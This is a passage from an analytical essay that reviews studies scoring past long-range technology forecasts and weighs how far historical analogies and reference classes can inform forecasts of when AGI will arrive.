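One way to avoid these distortions is to choose cases by a rule that ignores whether experts were surprised. Kokotajlo suggested starting from a list by AI Impacts, the group that also runs surveys of AI researchers, and checking how surprising each advance on it was at the time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looks for sudden jumps in measures such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic or the height of the tallest building. It measures each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. For example, if a measure had been growing by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

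AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the size of a jump is probably related to how much it surprised experts, but he thought the list must be less biased than cases chosen because they had surprised experts. Aird liked the idea of using the list, though he suspected from Muehlhauser's work on old forecasts that it would be hard to do.

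Comparing the list with the famous cases shows that a break in a trend is different from a surprise. The list includes nuclear weapons. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen from about half to twice that of TNT over roughly a thousand years, before early atomic bombs reached about 4,500 times that of TNT. But the Wrights' first flight is missing, because their machine was so slow that, even if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the fastest ships. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is on the list, although a newspaper had offered a large prize for it and several teams were preparing to try. The list also includes the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, which Grace thinks existed mainly because its designer liked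 the idea.

The list also has a selection effect, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump. It found at least one large, clear jump in 32% of them, and warns that its results give at most a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* instead took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. It judged that 12 of the 50 had seen a big jump, and guessed that about four of those, or 8% of all the technologies, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, since one counts trends and the other counts technologies, and the 8% depends on a guess. Still, the fourfold difference suggests how much the choice of cases can matter even when nobody is trying to prove a point.

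Both lists consist almost entirely of technologies that people succeeded in building, so they have the same limit as Kokotajlo's 100 advances. They could help to estimate how often experts failed to see a major advance coming, but not how often experts are right when they call something distant. For that, the rule has to select forecasts rather than technologies, regardless of how the forecasts turned out. It could, for instance, take every dated forecast in the proceedings of the 1958 Geneva conference, which would include Teller's along with the optimistic ones. But the forecasts about fusion would all depend on what happened to a single technology, so a fair sample would also have to cover many fields.

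## Finding a fair sample: studies that scored many past forecasts

Several researchers have checked every forecast they could from whole collections of old forecasts, whether or not it had become famous. An early example is George Wise's 1976 study of predictions that Americans published between 1890 and 1940. Wise found that specialists' predictions were hardly better than other people's. Later studies found success rates between 14% and 76% for long-range technology forecasts. Much of that variation comes from differences in what each researcher counted as a success.

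### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts from different scientific fields rated each item on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What were they thinking?" About 45 of the 100 items counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was at least "a good prediction" that had come true.

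The judges gave high ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts direct to homes. They gave some of the lowest ratings to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than 50% in all other fields. Albright suggests that forecasts about computing did better because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

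Kahn and Wiener also gave some idea of how sure they were, which is rare in old forecasts. They wrote that a responsible expert could be found to call each innovation very likely, and that they would "probably agree with about 90–95 per cent of these estimates." Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers a milder interpretation but thinks they probably did expect 90 to 95 of the 100 to happen. He points out that they gave odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%, to innovations on a second list in the book, which they called "less likely", so the items on the main list must have seemed more likely than that.

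If so, they were very overconfident. Giving 90% to 100 events of which 45 happen produces an average Brier score of 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Their misses were necessarily all on the optimistic side, because the list contained only things they expected to see by 2000. The book also lists ten radical possibilities that Kahn and Wiener did not expect by 2000, or perhaps ever. That list would be a better test of experts who call something far off, but Albright scored only the 100.

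### The largest sample

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) scored a much larger collection for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far it could rely on such forecasts. Open Philanthropy picked 17 documents for their rigour and relevance, not for how their forecasts had turned out. They included *The Year 2000*, *The Limits to Growth*, and reports by NASA and the United Nations. One document only repeated other people's forecasts. The other 16 yielded 761 forecasts that were specific enough to assess, all with horizons of at least ten years.

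Mullins's team determined the outcomes of 435 of the 761 forecasts. They left out the rest for lack of time or reliable information, and nobody knows whether those were more or less accurate than the ones they scored. Of the 435, 128 were about technology, and most of the others were about population, the economy, energy or natural resources.

Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 has a horizon of ten years, so the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. A thirty-year forecast could be off by up to nine years. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall within that range.

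By this standard, 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 41% of the population forecasts and 18% of the economic forecasts. Forecasts that extrapolated a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion.

The rule can be harsh on forecasters who gave a deadline. Mullins treated "by 2000" as a forecast for the year 2000. If someone wrote in 1970 that a technology would exist by 2000, and it arrived in 1985, the forecast was counted as wrong by fifteen years, even though most people would say it came true. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the work, reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in 2019. He thought that treating every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen led to some odd verdicts, and he advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

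### The 16% for experts

Of the 61 forecasts behind the low score for expert opinion, 60 come from one document, a 1964 study that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. These forecasts share the same authors, method and habits of wording, so they are closer to one case than to 60. If the RAND study went badly for reasons specific to it, the low score is weak evidence about experts in general, and so weak evidence against today's AI experts.

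Some of the RAND forecasts were also very hard to score. One said that the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, although soldiers had been firing bazookas since 1942. Another expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean anything from a universal vaccine to the ordinary vaccines that already existed. Mullins's team suspected that they were misreading forecasts like these, and they left the twelve largest errors out of their statistical analysis. One of the twelve was apparently the rocket weapon forecast, since it was an expert forecast made in 1964 for 1984, and the team dated the event to 1942.

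The other methods have a similar problem, because the forecasts for each came from only a few documents. The 48% success rate for trend extrapolation combines forecasts from a NASA report (68%), a United Nations report on city and rural populations (43%), and a report on agriculture (20%). Success rates differed more among these reports than between trend extrapolation and expert opinion. Populations also tend to change slowly, so a method that is often used to forecast population will look good whatever its merits.

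Mullins concluded that every method did better than an uninformed guess, but her test cannot show this. She tested whether each method was *worse* than guessing, and when there wasn't enough evidence that it was, she concluded that it was better. With the outliers removed, experts succeeded 17% of the time, compared with her estimate of 21% for a random guess. With only 58 forecasts, that gap could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the experts beat guessing.

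Even the 21% is probably too low, because Mullins averaged the success rate of a guess over horizons from one to 36 years, and the sample contained none shorter than ten. Longer horizons have wider windows, which are easier to hit by luck. Averaging from ten years upwards gives about 25%. Mullins also made the crude assumption that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. Muehlhauser wrote that he did not find her baseline convincing, but did not explain why.

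### Whether accuracy falls with the horizon

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. The 2018 study by Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, found no such decline, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years, and 36% beyond 20.

The two results can be reconciled. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, give the figures from Fye's study, which also used the 30% window. Forecasts succeeded 38 or 39% of the time for horizons of up to ten years and 14% of the time for longer ones. Mullins's sample started at ten years, so it had no short-range forecasts to compare with the long-range ones.

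The 30% window also makes some of the loss of accuracy harder to see, because the window grows with the horizon. Under Mullins's assumptions, a random guess at a ten-year horizon would succeed about 12% of the time, since the window covers seven years out of 59. At thirty years the window covers 19 years, and a random guess would succeed 32% of the time. So the ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing, but the forecasts beyond 20 years did only slightly better than guessing. The longer forecasts would be much less useful to someone who wanted the date to within five years.

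This doesn't explain the whole difference. Fye's team left out horizons of more than 20 years, so their long-range group should match Mullins's group of 11 to 20 years, yet it succeeded less than half as often. Mullins included subjects other than technology and used different documents, either of which could explain the gap. Its size suggests that nobody should treat 14% or 37% as *the* success rate of technology forecasts.

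### Too early or too late

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate as to underestimate how long an event would take. Mullins found the same in the larger sample. These are the best available results on conclusion (c), that forecasters in general err in a known direction, and they do not support it.

Both results leave out events that never happened, which makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. Mullins could calculate a date error for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, and those events happened on average about a year earlier than forecast. The other 187 include forecasts of events that still hadn't happened when the team checked, and forecasts of quantities, such as a rate of economic growth, which have no arrival date.

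The expert-sourced forecasts show that the dated events can be misleading on their own. Of the 58 forecasts, 39 still had no arrival date more than half a century after RAND published them, so the experts can look too optimistic when all their forecasts are counted. The other 19 had come true, on average about six years earlier than the experts had expected. A study of only those 19 would suggest that experts are too pessimistic.

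Fye and colleagues also concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when, because expert forecasts had the most events that came true. But in Mullins's data, only a third of the expert-sourced forecasts had come true, the smallest share of any method with a reasonably large sample, compared with two thirds of those based on measured trends. This is only weak evidence against Fye's rule because the expert figures come almost entirely from RAND, but the rule needs better support before anyone applies it to AI experts.

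### Judging whether instead of when

Kott and Perconti got a much more favourable result by asking an easier question. They collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a war novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged a statement true if by 2020 some developed country had built and tested the system it described, was selling it, or was using it, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit.

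The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and communications, scored 0.87, and those about technologies with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles, scored 0.65. This fits Albright's result for computers and communications. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though they could not explain why.

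The 0.76 measures whether the forecasters could tell which technologies were feasible within a generation. It is almost no evidence of how well they predicted timing, because a technology counted equally as a success for 2020 whether it appeared in 2001 or 2019. The score is also open to criticism because the judges worked for the organisation that would use the technology, and they scored the statements two years before the deadline.

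When Kott and Perconti turned the sources into statements they could score, they also changed what the forecasters had said. Where a writer had said that a technology might be possible if research went well, they recorded that it *would* be available. Some of the 81 statements contradict each other because they come from different writers. In one, laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms, while in another, an aircraft will carry a laser that can destroy other aircraft.

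The table shows how much the scoring rules differ.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000 | Eight judges on average thought it a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts with various horizons | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
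| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts with horizons of ten years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon, or within a stated range | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology in 2020 | Tested, on sale or in use anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Kott and Perconti also describe a small study of mental health care that, unusually, included forecasts of what would *not* happen. In 1981 forecasters considered 18 possible developments and expected nine to occur and nine not to. By 2011, they had been right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some skill, though 18 forecasts are too few to say how much.

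### Experts against other people

None of these technology studies collected probabilities from forecasters or compared experts with non-experts on the same questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did both, though mostly on political questions. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked specialists to forecast events one to five years ahead, both inside and outside their fields. Experts struggled to do better in their own field than people from other fields, and often failed to beat a simple extrapolation from base rates.

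Later writers often exaggerated this result. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, point out that the book did not show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. It also did not show that forecasting more than five years ahead is futile, because hardly any of the longer forecasts had come due when the book came out.

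In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that various borders would change. By 2022 enough time had passed for Tetlock and colleagues to score the 25-year forecasts. They counted forecasters as experts if the subject was part of their professional work.

On nuclear weapons, experts were more accurate than non-experts, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. The experts also beat a rule that always forecast the true base rate, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, expertise made no difference, with scores of 0.097 for experts and 0.092 for non-experts. Accuracy fell on both subjects as the forecast horizon grew, but two and a half times as fast on borders.

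The errors also went in different directions, even though the forecasters were the same kind of expert and worked in the same way. They overestimated how many countries would declare nuclear weapons and underestimated how many borders would change, though the second error was clear only at five years.

The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers chose slow-moving subjects where long-range forecasting might work. Most forecasters finished the nuclear questions in about an hour. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the experts' advantage depends heavily on a few countries. Still, the study disproves the claim that experts can never make useful forecasts 25 years ahead, and it shows that the value of expertise can vary greatly between related subjects.

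It also contains the best evidence in these studies on how often events happen after experts call them very unlikely. Forecasters had to round their probabilities to the nearest tenth, and 65% of their answers were zero, meaning "virtually impossible". Their stated probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by only four or five percentage points, which means that few of the events they dismissed can have happened. That is reassuring about dismissals in general, but most of these were easy, since many of the countries on the list had no active weapons programme.

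### Why a success rate is hard to interpret

In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts. Many are too vague to score. For example, in 1964 the RAND forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether the early internet qualifies depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. They also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody kept the records needed to check them.

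Old forecasts also seldom come with a stated confidence. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Without those numbers, a success rate of 37% can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident. Kahn and Wiener did indicate their confidence, but what they meant is open to dispute.

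A success rate also depends on how hard the questions were. Anyone can achieve a high success rate with predictions as easy as that the world's population in ten years will exceed five billion. A fair test would compare the forecasts with those from a simple method applied to the same questions at the same time, such as a poll of educated people or a straight line through past data. Studies of long-range forecasts rarely include such a comparison.

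Muehlhauser was also unsure how hard the forecasters had tried. Many exercises seem to have had no concrete plan to check the results, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known ones ever checked them. Forecasters probably had little to gain from being right. Someone who expects to be scored in ten years may think more carefully than someone writing an entertaining book. The old success rates may therefore be lower than careful forecasters can achieve, though nobody has shown by how much.

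People can read the same forecasting records in opposite ways because there is so little to compare them to. To test the view that forecasting the distant future is hopeless, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had the research group Arb examine non-fiction predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky 2022) reports that Asimov and Clarke got about half of their long-range predictions right and Heinlein about 35%.

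Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions were often detailed and not obvious, and less so by Clarke. He thought Heinlein's record was bad, since some of his correct predictions were things like the absence of time travel. But Karnofsky concluded that the three together did about as well as one might expect from thoughtful people making casual guesses. He thinks current forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust, because the forecasters have spent much longer on them and considered the counterarguments.

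A stricter reader can judge the same predictions to be failures. Karnofsky's percentages leave out ambiguous cases and also near misses, which a stricter reader would count as wrong. The scorers also marked as right a statement that computers' power to foster creativity "may well" be used to the fullest, which could hardly have turned out wrong. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's record depends even more on the standard used. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, but on a strict reading only about 7% of the predictions on the list Diamandis cited came true.

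The stricter standard is better for someone who needs to know whether a technology will exist by a given year, while Karnofsky's is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether thinking about the distant future is worth the effort. He admits that he has no clear benchmark for "fine" and that others could reasonably disagree. His argument that more effort should improve AI forecasts is plausible, but we can't test it with the three writers' records because all their predictions were casual.

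### Following measured trends

The studies fairly consistently suggest that forecasters do better when they have a trend to follow. Fye and colleagues found quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones. In Mullins's sample, trend extrapolation clearly beat expert opinion, though not computer models. Albright likewise attributes the good forecasts about computing to trends that were already visible.

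More recent work tests trend extrapolation directly, without relying on forecasts that people happened to write down. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) used historical cost data for 53 technologies and modeled each technology's cost as falling at a roughly constant percentage rate, with random shocks from year to year. They then made forecasts from earlier dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared them with what had happened. This let them work out how large the errors should be at each horizon, so that a new forecast could give a tested range instead of a single figure.

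Testing a forecasting method on historical data is a much better way to find out whether it works, because the researcher can make thousands of precise forecasts with the same rule. But this applies only to things that people have measured for years, and a technology with a long record of costs is one that someone managed to build and sell. Fusion power stations have no price history, so they cannot appear in such a sample, and the errors found in these tests don't measure the risk that a technology never arrives.

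Extrapolating a cost also doesn't give the date of an invention unless the forecaster knows what cost or performance the invention needs. Someone can correctly predict the price of computing in 2040 without knowing how much computing AGI requires. In his AI forecast, Kokotajlo extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, but uses judgement to decide what level of speedup amounts to full automation. The evidence in favour of extrapolating trends supports only the first of those steps.

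### How far the samples support (b) and (c)

Conclusion (b), that experts are usually wrong, is roughly true of forecasts that give a single date for a technology more than ten years away. These usually miss by a wide margin, and most of the forecasts that Fye and Mullins scored missed a fairly generous window. The conclusion is much less true of forecasts about whether a technology will exist at all by some distant year, which Kott and Perconti's forecasters did well on. A critic who says that "technology forecasts usually fail" needs to specify which kind of forecast an AI expert is supposed to have got wrong.

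A forecaster can also miss the window most of the time without making any mistake. The LEAP experts' median year for AGI was 2050, 24 years away. Under Mullins's rule, the forecast would succeed if AGI arrived between 2043 and 2057. Based on the panel's own figures, the chance of that is roughly 28% if AGI comes this century, and about 22% once we include the chance that it doesn't. Even if the panel is perfectly calibrated, its median year has a nearly four-in-five chance of failing the test. Mullins's 37% is therefore a reason to doubt anyone who is sure of a particular date, but not a reason to doubt the LEAP panel.

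These samples offer no good support for (c). Where researchers measured date errors across many subjects, early and late errors roughly balanced, even without counting events that never happened. Particular groups may still have a consistent bias. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal post based on wide reading, suggests that educated opinion greatly underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility better but often expect things too soon. That would explain why both sides of the AI argument find examples so easily. But these are one reader's impressions, and nobody has scored a sample to check them.

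The samples are least useful for judging experts who say that a new kind of technology is far off. Mullins's data contained no forecasts that something would not happen by a given date. The other technology studies had only a few, and Kahn and Wiener's list of ten unlikely possibilities is too short to support firm conclusions. The main evidence on such forecasts comes from Tetlock and colleagues, and it concerns borders and the spread of a weapon that already existed.

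Most of the forecasts these researchers scored were also about familiar things improving or spreading, such as better sensors, larger cities or cheaper computers. Some were about unprecedented inventions, such as human hibernation, but none of the studies gives a separate success rate for those. Being able to predict that drones will become common equipment for soldiers doesn't show that a forecaster could have predicted the first aeroplane.

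Technologies that nobody forecast are also missing from these studies. Kott and Perconti consider this a profound limitation of their study and of the field, since a country can suffer as much from a weapon its experts never thought of as from one they wrongly expected. Someone who scored every forecast physicists published in 1933 would find many about atomic energy but none about nuclear fission.

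## Judging whether a past case resembles AGI forecasting

Large samples of old forecasts contain few about entirely new kinds of invention, so people looking for historical evidence about AGI usually argue by analogy from single cases, such as Newcomb on flight or Rutherford on atomic energy. Kenny Easwaran, in a review of Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that analogies are much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments, and that people typically use them on subjects they don't yet understand well enough to make stronger arguments.

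People also use the same cases to support very different forecasts. Much like Yudkowsky, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) begins with the experts who called flight and spaceflight impossible, but it then argues that AGI is very unlikely within twenty years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses Rutherford's "moonshine" speech only to argue that nobody should be sure about dates.

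### What makes an analogy sound

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses Reid's argument to show how little such a list can establish. Aeroplanes and AGI have both had eminent doubters, rival teams and excited newspaper coverage, but these similarities alone give no reason to think that today's doubters are wrong.

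The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The features that the two cases share must be causally connected, in the old case, to the feature being inferred in the new one. The cases also must not be known to differ in any property that matters to that connection. Paul Bartha's 2010 account is similar but also allows connections that aren't causal, such as a mathematical proof. Under these conditions, a failed forecast is informative about AGI forecasting only if the two cases share whatever caused the original error and nothing we know about AGI forecasting removes that cause.

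Homi Bhabha's fusion forecast fails this test. He based it on the fission reactor, which engineers developed quickly because fission is fairly easy to control, but fusion is harder to control. Both technologies release energy from nuclei, and no known law of physics ruled out either, but those similarities had little to do with how fast engineers could develop them.

Both of Hesse's conditions are too strict if taken literally. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin noted that lightning shared twelve properties with the electricity in his laboratory. Metal points attracted that electricity, so he predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to points. Which differences are essential also depends on the argument. The fact that AI is software matters a great deal to an argument about how fast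 a new invention will spread, but perhaps not at all to one about whether outsiders will anticipate it.

A difference can even strengthen an analogy. The encyclopedia gives the example of microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Ancient Mars was probably warmer than Antarctica, which makes it less like Antarctica than Mars is today but also makes life there more likely. Similarly, AI companies have far more money than the Wrights had. Someone who thinks that experts underestimated what two brothers with little money could do might expect them to underestimate a richer effort even more.

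The strength of the conclusion also matters, because a weaker conclusion needs less support from the analogy. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument "not unplausible" because he concluded only that life on other planets was possible, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because we knew so little about the planets. We also know little about what building AGI involves. This is a serious problem for deriving a probability from Rutherford's mistake, but much less of one for concluding only that confident experts can be wrong.

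### Which class AGI belongs to

A probability estimated from a whole reference class, instead of one case, depends on which class is used, and AGI belongs to many. Ambitious inventions have a mixed record that includes both flight and fusion. Forecasters have done fairly well in computing, where about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications came true. The obvious lesson from earlier promises of human-level AI is that researchers expect too much too soon.

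Even a reference class of early AI forecasts depends on whose forecasts we include. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the early optimism came mainly from a few prominent people, while others, including the mathematician Claude Shannon, were much more cautious.

This is the reference class problem, and Tom Davidson's work for Open Philanthropy shows how much it can matter. In *Report on semi-informative priors*, Davidson (2021) estimated when AGI would arrive using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and their lack of success so far. He did not consider how well AI research was going. By AGI he meant computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task.

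The simplest version treats each calendar year as a trial that may succeed or fail. Suppose technologies in the chosen class have a 1 in X chance of arriving in the first year of serious effort. Each failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, so the chance falls to 1 in (X + 1) in the second year, 1 in (X + 2) in the third, and so on. This gives the technology about a 50% chance of arriving in the first X years, and Open Philanthropy describes Davidson's preferred assumption in those terms.

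We can use the rule to see how much the choice of class matters. If serious effort began in 1956, there have been about seventy failures. Multiplying the chances of failure for each of the next 24 years gives (X + 69)/(X + 93), so the chance of AGI by 2050 is 24/(X + 93).

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2050, given seventy years of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% |
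| 1 in 300 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

The first-year figures here are only illustrations, but Davidson also had to choose one. He considered several classes, including ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and developments that transform work and society. Plausible changes to the first-year chance affected his answer more than changes to any other input.

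Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* reports central estimates of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35% for 2100. The central estimates also allow for growth in the number of researchers and the computing power they use. The LEAP experts' estimate of roughly 40% by 2050 is far higher, which is reasonable only if developments in AI research justify going well above the base rate.

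A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's online introduction to his work, pointed out that the same figures should apply to other technologies in the same classes, perhaps including mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. Anyone who finds 20% by 2100 sensible for AGI but absurd for mind reading must be relying on something other than the technology's class. Another critic, commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that AI research doesn't come in clear-cut trials. This is a fair criticism of the model's realism, but the same weakness is harder to notice in a less mathematical argument from "most ambitious inventions".

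People often call such arguments "the outside view". The phrase originally meant forecasting from how a set of similar cases (a reference class) turned out, ignoring the details of the case at hand, a method that has done well in research on forecasting. Daniel Kokotajlo has warned that people now use it for almost anything, including extending a trend, deferring to a survey, subtracting something for hype, and dismissing AGI because it sounds like science fiction. His impression is that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and that the rest get undeserved credibility from the original method's record. He wants people to drop the phrase and say which method they mean.

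Yudkowsky, replying to Kokotajlo, suggested that if a new case differs more from the members of a class than they differ from one another, using the class is only an analogy. By this test, his own examples of the aeroplane and the reactor probably give us an analogy for AGI and not a base rate. Another commenter thought the difference between an analogy and a base rate was one of degree, because even someone who uses the last ten years to predict how late they will be with next year's Christmas presents has to judge that next year will be similar. But that judgement is much easier than deciding what AGI is like.

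### Whether the expert could have learned to forecast

If an expert has had no chance to learn how to make a certain kind of forecast, we have a reason to distrust that forecast even without an analogy to a past case. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* reports a clear consensus since the 1990s that experts do develop good judgement, but only under certain conditions.

Much of this consensus goes back to the psychologist James Shanteau. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he tried to explain why some researchers admired experts while others thought them little better than novices. He noticed that the two groups had studied experts in different jobs. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters do well, but stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts do badly. Experts tend to do well when the thing they judge stays the same, when similar problems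 recur, and when they soon find out whether they were right.

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied skilled firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree about experts but mostly agreed, concluding in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that skilled intuition needs an environment with reliable cues and enough practice to learn them. Some nurses could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, because the signs existed and the nurses had seen many sick babies. A trader has no such advantage in picking a stock, because the price already reflects any reliable public information. Confidence is little help in judging whether an intuition is right, since it often comes from how neatly the information fits together, not how good it is.

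Forecasting the date of a first invention meets neither condition. Each invention arrives only once, few people work closely on more than one or two, and someone who predicts a date forty years away may not live to find out whether they were right. Any warning signs that came before the aeroplane may also be useless for forecasting AGI.

Even when forecasters get feedback, it can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor who had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. AI forecasters have a milder version of this problem. Anyone who has said every year since 1956 that AGI wouldn't arrive that year has always been right, and will be right every year until it arrives. That record could make a forecaster very confident,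 even though it doesn't show any skill.

Experts can be skilled at one part of their work but not another. Auditors may be good at checking accounts but bad at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Each glide quickly tested Wilbur Wright's ideas about lift and balance, but nothing had tested his sense of how far off powered flight was. AI researchers similarly find out within days or weeks whether many of their experiments work. Their account of what current systems can't do, and why, therefore deserves more trust than their forecast of when AGI will arrive.

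Kahneman and Klein also describe how people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. This could explain why, as Yudkowsky claims, "fifty years" means "I don't see how to do it". An expert who can't work out when the breakthrough will come may instead report how difficult the problem feels.

Kahneman and Klein went too far in calling long-term political forecasting "simply impossible". Experts did fairly well on Tetlock's 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, which he had not yet scored when Kahneman and Klein wrote. But predicting that most countries will stay as they are is not much like forecasting an invention. Their two conditions are also about intuition, and some AI forecasters use explicit models whose steps other people can check. The conditions still matter where a model's inputs are intuitive, as with Kokotajlo's figure for the speedup that amounts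 to full automation.

Today's forecasters may also know more about forecasting. In its review of old forecasts, Open Philanthropy noted that many of its staff had practised calibration for several hours and knew to start from a base rate, while probably very few of the experts in Tetlock's early studies had any such training. If past experts failed because they were careless about probabilities, better habits could make such failures less likely. But nobody has shown that the training helps with forecasts decades ahead. Poor feedback also isn't evidence that experts err in one particular direction, so it gives equal reason to doubt confident forecasts of near and distant AGI.

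### Using analogies more carefully

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2007) tested whether experts forecast better when they have to set out their analogies. They asked experts to predict the decisions people would make in eight conflicts. In their method, an expert lists similar past conflicts, rates how similar each one is, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then works out the forecast from these answers, so the expert can't ignore an analogy that contradicts the forecast they prefer.

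Unaided expert forecasts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while structured forecasts were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% when experts could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of a situation like the closest one. Working with other people didn't improve accuracy.

The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a thesis on the same research, has similar results, but its experts made only 60 solo forecasts with structured analogies and 96 without, so luck could explain a good part of the gap. The 60% figure also doesn't show that adding a second analogy makes experts more accurate, because those who could think of two, and had seen something similar themselves, may have known more. Role-playing did better still, with 62% of forecasts right when students acted out the conflicts.

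Expertise alone did little to improve forecasts of these conflicts. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found the experts only slightly more accurate, with no advantage for the more experienced ones. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time, compared with 41% for low-confidence ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, with only 68 forecasts in one group and 35 in the other, but it doesn't suggest that confident forecasts were more accurate.

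These accuracy figures are weak evidence about AGI forecasts. The experts were predicting decisions with a known set of possible outcomes, and some had been in similar situations, whereas nobody has experienced the arrival of AGI. The method is still useful because someone who has to list several cases and rate their similarity before working out what they imply will find it harder to mention flight and leave out fusion, or the reverse.

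### What to compare

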